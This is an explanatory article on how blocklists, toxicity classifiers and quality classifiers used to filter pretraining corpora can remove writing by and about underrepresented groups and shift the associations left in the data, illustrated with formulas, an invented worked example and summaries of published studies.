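# How pretraining data filters skew what language models associate with underrepresented groups and concepts

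## What does a pretraining filter do, and what is a concept association?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection, or corpus, that comes mostly from the web. Developers first pass the corpus through filters, which are rules and classifiers that select documents or sentences to delete. Many of these filters are meant to remove abuse. But people who suffer abuse also write about it, quote it, turn old insults into names for themselves, and discuss sex and illness in words that pornographers and bullies use. A filter that removes the abuse may therefore also remove most of what a group says about itself.

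*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) quotes a critic who found "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen" the most compelling characters in the work under review. Automated systems flagged the sentence for removal, but human readers would have kept it. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for the study and would have kept 88.5% of the text that pretraining filters had flagged. That figure is not the filters' error rate on the web as a whole, because the sample deliberately includes many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, but it does suggest that the critic's sentence is not an isolated case.

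### From web page to training text

The steps below follow an invented page, a personal essay in which a transgender woman describes coming out to her family, quotes the slur a stranger shouted at her, and repeats her doctor's advice about hormones and sex. No developer runs exactly this sequence, but each step comes from a pipeline that a developer has described in print.

Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has run since 2007, downloads the page. A program strips out the menus and layout code and keeps the text. Another program checks the address against a list of banned sites and, if the essay's host is listed, discards the essay without reading its text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used such a list to keep adult content out of FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

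The next step is language detection. A small classifier, a model that sorts texts or scores them, estimates the probability that the page is in English. The pipeline deletes the page if the estimate falls below a cutoff score, called the threshold. Developers choose different thresholds. FineWeb's is 0.65. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a threshold of 0.99 for C4, an earlier corpus made from a single snapshot of April 2019. An essay that switches to Spanish for the grandmother's lines could pass at 0.65 and fail at 0.99. Simple rules then remove pages that are very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols, and deduplication removes copies.

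A blocklist, which may be applied at this stage, removes any document or sentence that contains a listed word. C4's list includes "sex", so it would remove the essay, including its medical advice.

Suppose the developer uses a toxicity classifier instead of a blocklist. The classifier scores how likely readers are to find the essay abusive, hateful or obscene, and the quoted slur may well raise the score. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes this kind of filtering for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The developers scored web text in nine languages and deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each.

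If the essay passes that step, it must also pass a quality classifier, which scores how closely a text resembles a chosen set of good documents. FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection from FineWeb, contains only pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. A story about a family quarrel could score 2 and be excluded even if it contains no rude words.

At the end, the pipeline keeps the essay or deletes it. Some developers also use the quality score to decide how often the model trains on a page. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes sorting the web text into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 quality tiers, so that the developers could repeat pages from the better tiers.

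Very little web text remains after filtering and deduplication. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents; rules and language detection left 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Reflection, the developer, started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text and had 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after rule-based filtering and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Duplicates and junk account for most of the loss, but the classifier still removed more than half of the text that reached it.

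### Blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 model reports and found that developers use all three kinds of filter.

Blocklists are fast, take little compute and are easy to inspect. The one behind C4 is titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", and its makers first wrote it to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Its entries range from "porn" to racist and homophobic slurs, and the filter removes any page that contains one, regardless of who uses the word or why. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this step. The blocklist cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut the number of tokens by 21%. The deleted documents were therefore about three times as long, on average, as those that stayed, presumably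 because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

A word's meaning depends on the sentence around it, which word lists ignore. Toxicity classifiers try to do better by learning from examples. The Apertus team used a dataset that rates texts for five kinds of harm: bias over race or origin, over gender or sexuality, over religion, and over ability, and violence or abuse. Toxic examples were scarce, so the team counted any text with a total rating above zero as toxic. A mild rating for one kind of harm therefore counted as much as severe ratings for all five. The team then added an equal number of harmless texts and trained a small network for each language to tell the two apart. The filter deletes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, regardless of how many are toxic.

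The text a quality classifier selects depends on what its developer counts as good. *Olmo 3* used chatbot conversations, instructions and ELI5, a set of questions with long plain-language answers, as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 pages for educational value, with a focus on primary and middle school knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model on most of those grades and used it to score all of FineWeb. Filtering at a threshold of 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

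Neither definition depends much on whether a page is well written. Reflection's developers built a small test set of web pages with clear good or bad labels, chosen to expose typical mistakes such as rejecting well-written pages on taboo subjects. They measured how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.52, another widely used open classifier 0.65, and Reflection's own 0.91. Because the score combines taboo subjects with other hard cases, we can't tell how much of the failure came from taboo subjects.

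Developers filter web text because it contains a lot of boilerplate and gibberish, and training on that largely wastes computing time. Penedo and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (37% versus 33%), and on ARC, a set of school science questions (57% versus 46%). Developers also use toxicity filters so that models produce less abuse. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which such filtering reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores somewhat.

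The quality argument for filtering may not hold indefinitely. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. Small models and briefly trained models did better on filtered text, but the unfiltered sample beat all five versions once models were large enough and had trained for long enough. They estimate that the same could happen with an archive of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 300,000 times the compute used to pretrain Beam, so developers still have reason to filter for now. The comparison also uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and does not affect the case for removing abuse.

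### Entities, contexts and associations

An entity is a person, group, place or subject that a text can mention. Its context is the kind of text that mentions it, such as a memoir, a crime report or a health guide. A filter's keep rate for a kind of document is the share of those documents that it keeps, and this rate can vary widely between contexts.

Reflection's developers applied a standard set of rules, the sort that many pipelines run near the start, to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages they had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each field, presumably because they were written for ordinary prose rather than formulas and code. The developers gave these subjects separate filters. Anyone who can label the documents can also calculate the share of tokens that a filter removes from memoirs by deaf writers or news from Honduras.

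An association is a measure of how much more often an entity and a context, or an entity and a word, occur together than chance predicts. (People also use the word for how strongly a trained model links the two.) The usual measure in text is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of how often two things occur together divided by how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

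Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 1,000 mention a certain group and 20,000 are crime reports. If the two were unrelated, 2% of the documents that mention the group, or 20, would be crime reports. If the actual number is 80, that is four times the number expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. With 20 such documents the PMI would be 0, and with 5 it would be −2.

PMI is unreliable for rare entities, which are the ones at issue here. If only 10 documents mention a village, we would expect 0.2 crime reports among them by chance. A single burglary story then gives a PMI of about 2.3, higher than the group's PMI from 80 reports.

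Dodge and colleagues took pointwise mutual information (PMI) from a 1990 paper by Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks and applied it to a different pair, the mention of an identity in a document and the removal of that document by C4's blocklist. A high PMI means that documents mentioning the identity are removed more often than documents in general.

Associations can differ between a corpus and a filtered selection from it. Penedo and colleagues found that words for religions in FineWeb tended to appear with words about intimacy, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". In FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, the links to intimacy were weaker, and typical pairs included "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". The developers did not set out to create these associations, which came with the pages about history and health. The differences between the two datasets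 were modest, and Penedo and colleagues describe the biases in FineWeb across gender, religion and age as not strong.

### Less text, a different mix, and worse treatment

"Underrepresented" can describe a social group, such as transgender people, whose own writing makes up little of the corpus, or a single person or place that few pages mention, such as a minor poet or the village above. Developers also sometimes make a subject scarce on purpose, even one that is common on the web. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's conduct, used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from the training data. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers accepted many false positives so that it would miss little, and they replaced the flagged documents with others from the text they had kept.

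Whatever the entity, people who worry about filters tend to run together three different effects.

A filter can leave less text about the entity. If it deleted half of the 1,000 documents about the group at random, the model would have half as many examples to learn from, but crime reports would make up the same share of those examples, and the PMI would stay very close to 2.

A filter can also change the mix of contexts in which a group is mentioned. If it deletes memoirs and health guides more readily than crime reports, crime takes up a larger share of the remaining text about the group, even if plenty of that text survives. Detecting this shift requires sorting the documents by context, because counting mentions before and after filtering won't reveal it.

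Worse treatment means that the finished model insults the group, gets facts about it wrong, or serves its members badly. Only tests on models can establish whether this happens, ideally tests comparing two models that differ only in the filter. The answer may change again in post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant and shapes its behavior.

Dodge and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, which withhold a benefit from a group, from representational harms, which portray the group badly. They class the blocklist's deletions as allocational and predict that models will work poorly on text from and about the affected groups. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it by training models with and without the blocklist.

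Dodge and colleagues compared text with behaviour in one case, though it did not involve a filter. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose pretraining had used C4. In each question, the model had to choose between people of two ethnicities, for example to say which was a bad driver. It tended to choose "Jewish" for flattering answers and avoid "Arab" for them. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The text and the model lean the same way, but with a single pair of groups that would happen by chance half the time, and Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link.

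## How can removing documents change what the remaining text says about an entity?

When a filter removes documents about an entity, the change in the mix of contexts depends only on the original mix and the fraction of documents the filter keeps from each context.

Let e stand for an entity and c for a context, such as crime news. Before filtering, context c makes up a share s(c | e) of the documents about e. Let r(e, c) be the keep rate for documents about e in that context, and r(e) the keep rate for all documents about e together. The share after filtering, s′(c | e), is

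s′(c | e) = s(c | e) × r(e, c) / r(e)

If there are N documents about e, the filter keeps N × r(e) of them, of which N × s(c | e) × r(e, c) are in context c. Dividing the second number by the first gives the formula.

The overall keep rate r(e) is the average of the keep rates r(e, c) across contexts, weighted by how common each context was before filtering. A context gains share if its keep rate is above r(e) and loses share if it is below. If the filter deletes documents uniformly, r(e, c) equals r(e) in every context, and the shares stay the same.

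### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. A corpus contains 10,000 documents about a group, and two filters, A and B, treat those documents differently.

| Kind of document | Before | A keeps | Left | Share | B keeps | Left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person and community writing | 4,000 (40%) | 10% | 400 | 12.0% | 85% | 3,400 | 47.8% |
| Health and education | 2,000 (20%) | 30% | 600 | 18.1% | 90% | 1,800 | 25.3% |
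| Crime and court news | 2,000 (20%) | 80% | 1,600 | 48.2% | 80% | 1,600 | 22.5% |
| Politely worded hostile comment | 1,000 (10%) | 70% | 700 | 21.1% | 30% | 300 | 4.2% |
| Explicit abuse | 1,000 (10%) | 2% | 20 | 0.6% | 2% | 20 | 0.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 33.2% | 3,320 | | 71.2% | 7,120 | |

Filter A reduces abuse from 10% of the text to 0.6%, as its developer intended. But the combined share of crime news and polite hostility rises from 30% to 69%, and the share written by the group itself falls from 40% to 12%.

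Filter B removes the same amount of abuse as filter A but improves the mix. Crime news and polite hostility together fall to 27%, and first-person writing rises to 48%. Crime news alone still gains a little, because its keep rate of 80% is above the average of 71.2%. So removing abuse doesn't have to skew the mix. Filter A does its damage by deleting memoirs and health guides and by missing polite hostility.

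Filter A cuts the number of hostile documents, polite and abusive together, from 2,000 to 720, but their share barely changes, from 20% to 22%. This is a clear improvement if a model picks up hostility from the sheer number of hostile documents it reads, but not if the proportion is what matters. These figures alone can't show which is the case.

The formula also applies to real filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a quality classifier that kept 55% of the sentences in their sample but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The flagged sentences' share of the text therefore grew by a factor of 0.693 / 0.55, or about 1.26, so a quality classifier can't stand in for a toxicity filter. The text didn't necessarily become 26% more harmful, because many of the flags were probably mistaken.

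Small differences in keep rates also compound, because a page has to pass every step of the pipeline. If each of four filters keeps 95% of the crime reports that reach it and 80% of the memoirs, 81% of the crime reports and 41% of the memoirs pass all four. An audit of any one step would find a gap of 15 percentage points, which may not look alarming. The same formula covers repeated pages, such as those in the Olmo team's higher-quality tiers, if r is the average number of copies a model trains on, which can be more than one.

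### The change in PMI

Shares describe the text about one entity. PMI also depends on how common the context is in the whole corpus, so it needs two more keep rates: r(c), for all documents in context c, whichever entities they mention, and r, for the whole corpus.

Filtering multiplies P(e, c), the probability that a document both mentions e and belongs to c, by r(e, c) / r. It multiplies P(e) by r(e) / r and P(c) by r(c) / r. Putting these into the definition of PMI and subtracting the old value leaves

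change in PMI = log₂ [ (r(e, c) × r) / (r(e) × r(c)) ]

The original probabilities cancel out, so the change depends only on the four keep rates. If deletion is uniform, all four rates are equal, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose filter A keeps 60% of the whole corpus, 33.2% of all documents about the group, and 80% of crime news, whether or not it is about the group. The PMI between the group and crime news still rises by log₂ [ (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.332 × 0.8) ], or 0.85, making the association 1.8 times as strong, because the filter deleted so much of the other text about the group. An auditor who looked only at crime reports would find equal treatment and miss the effect.

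PMI can also stay the same while the share changes. If filter A kept only 33.2% of the whole corpus, the change in PMI would be zero even though crime news had gone from 20% of the text about the group to 48%, because crime's share of the whole corpus would have grown by the same factor. PMI is therefore the better measure of whether a filter singles a group out, while the share is the better measure of how the training data portrays the group, so I would want an audit to report both.

 

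Comparing two groups is simpler because the word's overall frequency cancels out. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) subtract one group's PMI with a word from another's, which leaves the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is to appear near one group than near the other. They found that "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near words for women as near words for men in Wikipedia.

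The same cancellation applies to filters, so an auditor comparing two groups needs the keep rates for only those two. Suppose two groups start with the same mix of documents, and a pipeline treats the first as filter A does and the second as filter B does. Crime news then makes up 48.2% of the text about the first group and 22.5% of the text about the second, and the gap in PMI rises from 0 to 1.1.

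Epidemiologists call this problem selection bias, and they correct for it with a similar ratio of selection probabilities. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) compared Covid-19 deaths among lung patients who used one of two kinds of inhaler. The hospital records left out people who fell severely ill but never reached a hospital. Among admitted patients, the odds of death were nearly the same for both inhalers, with a ratio of 1.07. The team then assumed different odds of death for the missing patients. Doubling the odds for those who used one of the inhalers raised the corrected ratio to 1.28, and halving them lowered it to 0.81, though none of these ratios was clearly different from 1.

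Researchers who study a published corpus are in much the same position if the developer hasn't released the deleted pages. They can assume a range of keep rates and check how much their conclusions change. Sometimes the change will be small. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, a study of survey participants, reports an odds ratio of 0.69 between smoking and having a bowel examination in the full data, and 0.76 among the people who let researchers link their records.

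### Why rare entities are more exposed

Now suppose the corpus contains 150 documents about the group instead of 10,000, with the same mix and filter A's keep rates. About 50 documents remain, about six of them first-person. The expected shares are the same as before, so rarity doesn't make the skew worse on average, but the actual shares depend much more on chance.

If each of the 60 original first-person documents has an independent 10% chance of surviving the filter, between 2 and 11 will survive about 97% of the time. First-person writing could then make up anywhere from 4% to 20% of the remaining text. For the group with 10,000 documents, similar random variation would put the share between about 11% and 13%.

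Filters often keep or delete pages from one website together, because those pages tend to share a subject, a style and an address. This makes the skew worse than if each document survived independently. If five of the six surviving first-person pages come from one blog and the developer bans that blog, only one page is left. If the pipeline instead lets through an archive with 20 more memoirs, first-person writing rises to 37% of the text. Neither change would be noticeable for a group with thousands of surviving documents.

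A model's training text in a small language can also come from only a few kinds of source. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half of the documents in 70% of the combinations. Much of that concentration must come from the web itself, where some languages have little else, so it isn't evidence of a filter's effect.

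Small numbers also make the skew harder to measure. Valentini and colleagues give a standard error for the difference in PMI between two groups, roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the number of times the context occurs with each group. With six first-person documents on one side and a very large number on the other, the 95% interval stretches by a factor of about 2.2 in each direction. With 400 documents it stretches by about 10%. An auditor could easily miss a real distortion in the text about a rare entity, or report one that is only noise. (How well a model learns from so few documents is a separate problem.)

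### Harmless sentences on deleted pages

So far we have treated each document as having one context, but a page can contain many. A filter that deletes whole documents deletes every sentence on the page because of the worst one. If a festival programme lists thirty performers and one act's name contains a slur, the filter deletes the programme, and the other twenty-nine each lose a mention.

Stranisci and colleagues collected 72,659 sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, and sampled 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. A rule that deletes whole documents would have removed all of these unflagged sentences too, about 3.5 for each flagged one. Three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, also rated nearly all of the unflagged sentences safe. The strictest rated about 4% unsafe and the most lenient about 1.5%.

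Deleting whole documents can also remove long documents more often than short ones, even when the filter's error rate per sentence is the same for both. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of sentences at random, regardless of topic, and removes any document with a flagged sentence. A five-sentence news brief then survives 90% of the time, and a sixty-sentence memoir 30% of the time. The gap would usually be smaller in practice because real errors cluster on certain pages, but C4's blocklist also removed unusually long documents.

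Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how this affects a trained model. They wanted to limit what models learned about medicine while preserving what they learned about biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters on educational web text, after filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the individual tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. When the two methods worsened predictions of medical text equally, removing whole documents worsened predictions of biology text more. The experiment concerns a subject rather than a social group, but the mechanism is the same, because removing a document also removes the other material in it.

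### Removing articles and retraining

The formulas above describe text, but skewed text doesn't necessarily produce an equally skewed model. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) was an early direct test of this link. A word embedding is a simple kind of language model that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words that appear near similar words get similar lists. Theory suggests that PMI should matter here. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) recounts Levy and Goldberg's 2014 result that word2vec, a popular embedding method, in effect compresses a table of PMI values.

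Brunet and colleagues worked mainly with GloVe, another embedding method, and 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured bias with a standard test that compares how close science and arts words are to male and female words. A positive score means science leans male and arts leans female. The full set of articles scored 1.14.

The researchers wanted to know how much each article contributed to that score. It was impractical to retrain the model 1.4 million times, leaving out one article each time, so they used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a trained model's parameters would change if part of the data were missing. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embedding five times for each set. The estimated and actual scores agreed closely, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in every set-up.

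Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the total, reversed the score. Removing the top 10,000 also lowered a word2vec embedding's score from 1.35 to 0.11, although the team had picked the articles using GloVe. In a smaller experiment on Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that most weakened the stereotype made the bias worse, raising the score by 32%.

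One article that weakened the stereotype was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about gaps in pay and recognition. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened it. A filter that scored complaints about sexism as sexist would delete that article and keep the obituaries.

But these removals were chosen to change the score as much as possible. When six random sets of 10,000 New York Times articles were removed instead, none changed the score significantly. A toxicity filter lies between these extremes, since its choices are neither random nor aimed at a particular bias test. The experiment shows that a tiny, selective deletion can change what an embedding learns, but it doesn't measure how much a typical filter changes it.

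Rare words accounted for much of the effect. Many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and removing articles moved the positions of rarer words more. Brunet and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the bias test, because a few articles can swing the average by moving one or two rare words. The small-sample argument predicts the same pattern for rare entities.

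Their results also show that PMI is an imperfect guide to which documents contribute to bias. Bias scores calculated from PMI tracked the embedding's scores fairly well, with a squared correlation of 0.725. But removing the ten Wikipedia articles chosen with PMI as the largest contributors to the bias lowered the score by only 4%, while removing the ten chosen with influence functions lowered it by 40%. Some of the most influential New York Times articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. An embedding can link two words through a third, which a count of direct co-occurrences misses.

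Tracing a model's habits to particular documents is harder with today's language models, which are far larger than GloVe and also go through post-training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model keeps giving one answer when many would do, such as "Monarch" whenever someone asks for a random butterfly. They took 1,590 such habits in a version of Olmo 3 and searched its fine-tuning data, the examples used in the first step of post-training, for a source. For most of the habits, they found no example that explained the answer. They did not search the pretraining text, where the more stubborn habits often seem to begin. Brunet's result may therefore still carry over to large models, but we can't assume that removing a few hundred documents would have the same effect.

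## Why do toxicity and quality classifiers reject text about some groups?

Suppose an auditor finds that a filter flags 20% of the documents that mention one group and 8% of those that mention another. The filter may make more mistakes about the first group, or people may write more abuse about it. The flag rate depends on both:

flag rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

The base rate, b, is the share of documents about a group that are abusive. The filter correctly flags a share t of the abusive documents and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, which is the false-positive rate.

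Suppose a filter catches 80% of abusive documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones for both of two groups. If 4% of the documents about the first group and 20% of those about the second are abusive, the filter flags 8% and 20% of them, respectively. Only a fifth of the text it removes about the second group is harmless. But it would also flag 20% of the documents about the second group if only 4% were abusive and it wrongly flagged 17.5% of the harmless ones. In that case, 84% of the removed text would be harmless.

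The number of documents removed doesn't show whether a classifier misjudges text about a group or whether more of that text is abusive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) instead defines fairness as roughly equal error rates, whichever group a text mentions. A classifier that is fair in this sense still removes more text about a group that attracts more abuse. To calculate error rates, people have to label which texts are abusive, and classifiers learn from such labels too. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, people direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so the names of those groups appear in abusive training examples, and classifiers can learn to associate the names with abuse. Second, annotators who don't know a dialect mistake it for abuse.

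### Identity words in abusive comments

An early toxicity classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high score. Its developers worked at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. Some identity words were much more common in the toxic comments:

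| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Raters marked 9.6% of the comments in a held-out test set as toxic. If the training set had a similar rate, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier given only that word would be right most often by predicting "toxic". Context could correct that prediction, but the classifier had few examples to learn from, since only about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 25 contained "transgender".

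Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 test sentences by putting identity words into templates, so they could measure the classifier's error separately from the base rate of toxicity. For example, "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word fills the blank, and "I hate all ___" is toxic. Every word goes into the same templates, so any difference in false-positive rates between words must be the classifier's error.

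To fix this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented words. For each word, they added enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the dataset average. They did this separately for short and long comments, since short ones are more often toxic. The variation in false-positive rates between words fell by 29%, whereas adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages didn't reduce it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary comments, ranking a toxic comment above a harmless one about 96% of the time. The experiment shows that the imbalance was one cause of the errors, but most of the variation remained, so either the fix was too weak or the errors also had other causes.

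An auditor may prefer real sentences because templates are artificial. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) swap only the identity word in a sentence and compare the scores. The comparison doesn't depend on correct labels or on the texts about each group being equally hard to judge.

Many comments containing "gay" on Wikipedia's discussion pages were abusive, so a high average toxicity score for them was partly right. The scores become misleading when a developer applies the same classifier to memoirs, health guides and news, where text containing the word is probably abusive much less often.

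A classifier can also rank comments well within each group and still be unfair between groups. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that ranked toxic comments above harmless ones 93% of the time within each of three groups, but only 79% of the time when they pooled the groups, because all the scores for one group were too high. Pretraining filters usually apply a single threshold to all groups. The Apertus filter, for example, deletes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. If the scores for one group are all too high, such a filter will delete a disproportionate share of the documents about that group.

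### Annotators and African American English

A text can get a high toxicity score without naming any group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English just means "I saw him yesterday". The toxicity classifier Perspective scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%.

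Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive, abusive or hateful language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

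Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. One wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the other collection, the false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates were calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If the crowdworkers labeled too many harmless African American English tweets offensive, the real false-positive rate for the dialect is probably higher, because some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged were harmless.

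The crowdworkers may have been right that the tweets in one dialect were more offensive, particularly in the smaller collection, whose makers had found their tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and say in a footnote that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

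In one experiment, annotators judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, they answered "yes" in 42.5% of their judgements of African American English tweets. That fell to 33.1% when the task stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when it asked them to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the difference of 9 to 12 percentage points must come from the annotators and what they knew.

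The experiment doesn't establish which answers were right. About 75% of the annotators were white, and after a mention of race, some may have held back from flagging tweets to avoid seeming prejudiced. A better test would have fluent speakers of the dialect label the tweets while seeing the surrounding conversation. Differences between their labels and the crowdworkers' would be annotation error, and any difference between dialects in the fluent speakers' labels would be a difference in base rates.

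### Words that depend on who is writing

Some slurs are abusive from a stranger but can be a friendly greeting between friends. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much the writer's identity matters. They collected tweets with reclaimed slurs, such as "I wish I had another queer coworker", by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. They removed the slurs to make 109 templates, then filled each gap with several different slurs for queer and transgender people, one at a time. Two of six gender-queer annotators judged each sentence twice, first as if someone the slur describes had written it and then as if an outsider had. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider.

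How often sentences like these are harmful depends mostly on who wrote them. A word list ignores the author, and a classifier that reads only the sentence often cannot determine who the author is. Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers and three language models, and all five flagged many harmless insider posts. GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts, but annotators judged only 18% of the posts it flagged to be harmful. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about four in five of the harmless posts.

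Telling a model more about the author can greatly reduce how often it flags harmless posts. By the same calculation, Llama 2 wrongly flagged about 70% of the harmless insider posts when it had only the text, but about 20% when it was also told that an insider had written the post and shown four worked examples. With this added information, it also caught fewer of the harmful posts (78% instead of 90%).

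Web pages seldom identify their author, but the wording can show that the author belongs to the group being discussed, as when someone writes "us". The annotators agreed that 464 of the posts clearly came from insiders. Only 5% of GPT-3.5's flags on these posts were correct. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of such clues, but that seems too strong, because the published figures imply that just 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. When harm is that rare, most flags will be wrong even if the classifier is fairly good. GPT-3.5's false-positive rate on these posts works out at about 60%, which is very poor but lower than the roughly 80% for all the insider posts. The share of correct flags fell because harmful posts were rarer, so the fall doesn't show that the model made more errors.

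The researchers deliberately chose sentences that are hard to classify, taking their templates from posts that Detoxify, one of the tested classifiers, had already scored as highly toxic. These rates therefore don't describe queer writing in general.

Classifiers can learn to recognize harmless uses of a word if their training data contains enough examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2021 test in which four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right about only 18 to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. The paper suggests that the training data contained many examples of friendly swearing but very few of slurs used in a friendly way. Dixon's experiment with added Wikipedia passages supports this explanation.

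### The reference texts behind quality classifiers

A quality classifier favours text that resembles its reference texts, including in ways unrelated to quality. The classifier for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages recommended by Reddit users from a random sample of the web. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are a useful test because they are all one kind of text, and researchers can learn a good deal about the community around a school from its address.

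Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban places, scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and a school where local house prices were twice as high would score 1 point higher. Together, the social factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

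Subject matter affected scores more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces about 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. This small penalty falls on memoirs and personal essays, where people often write about their own group.

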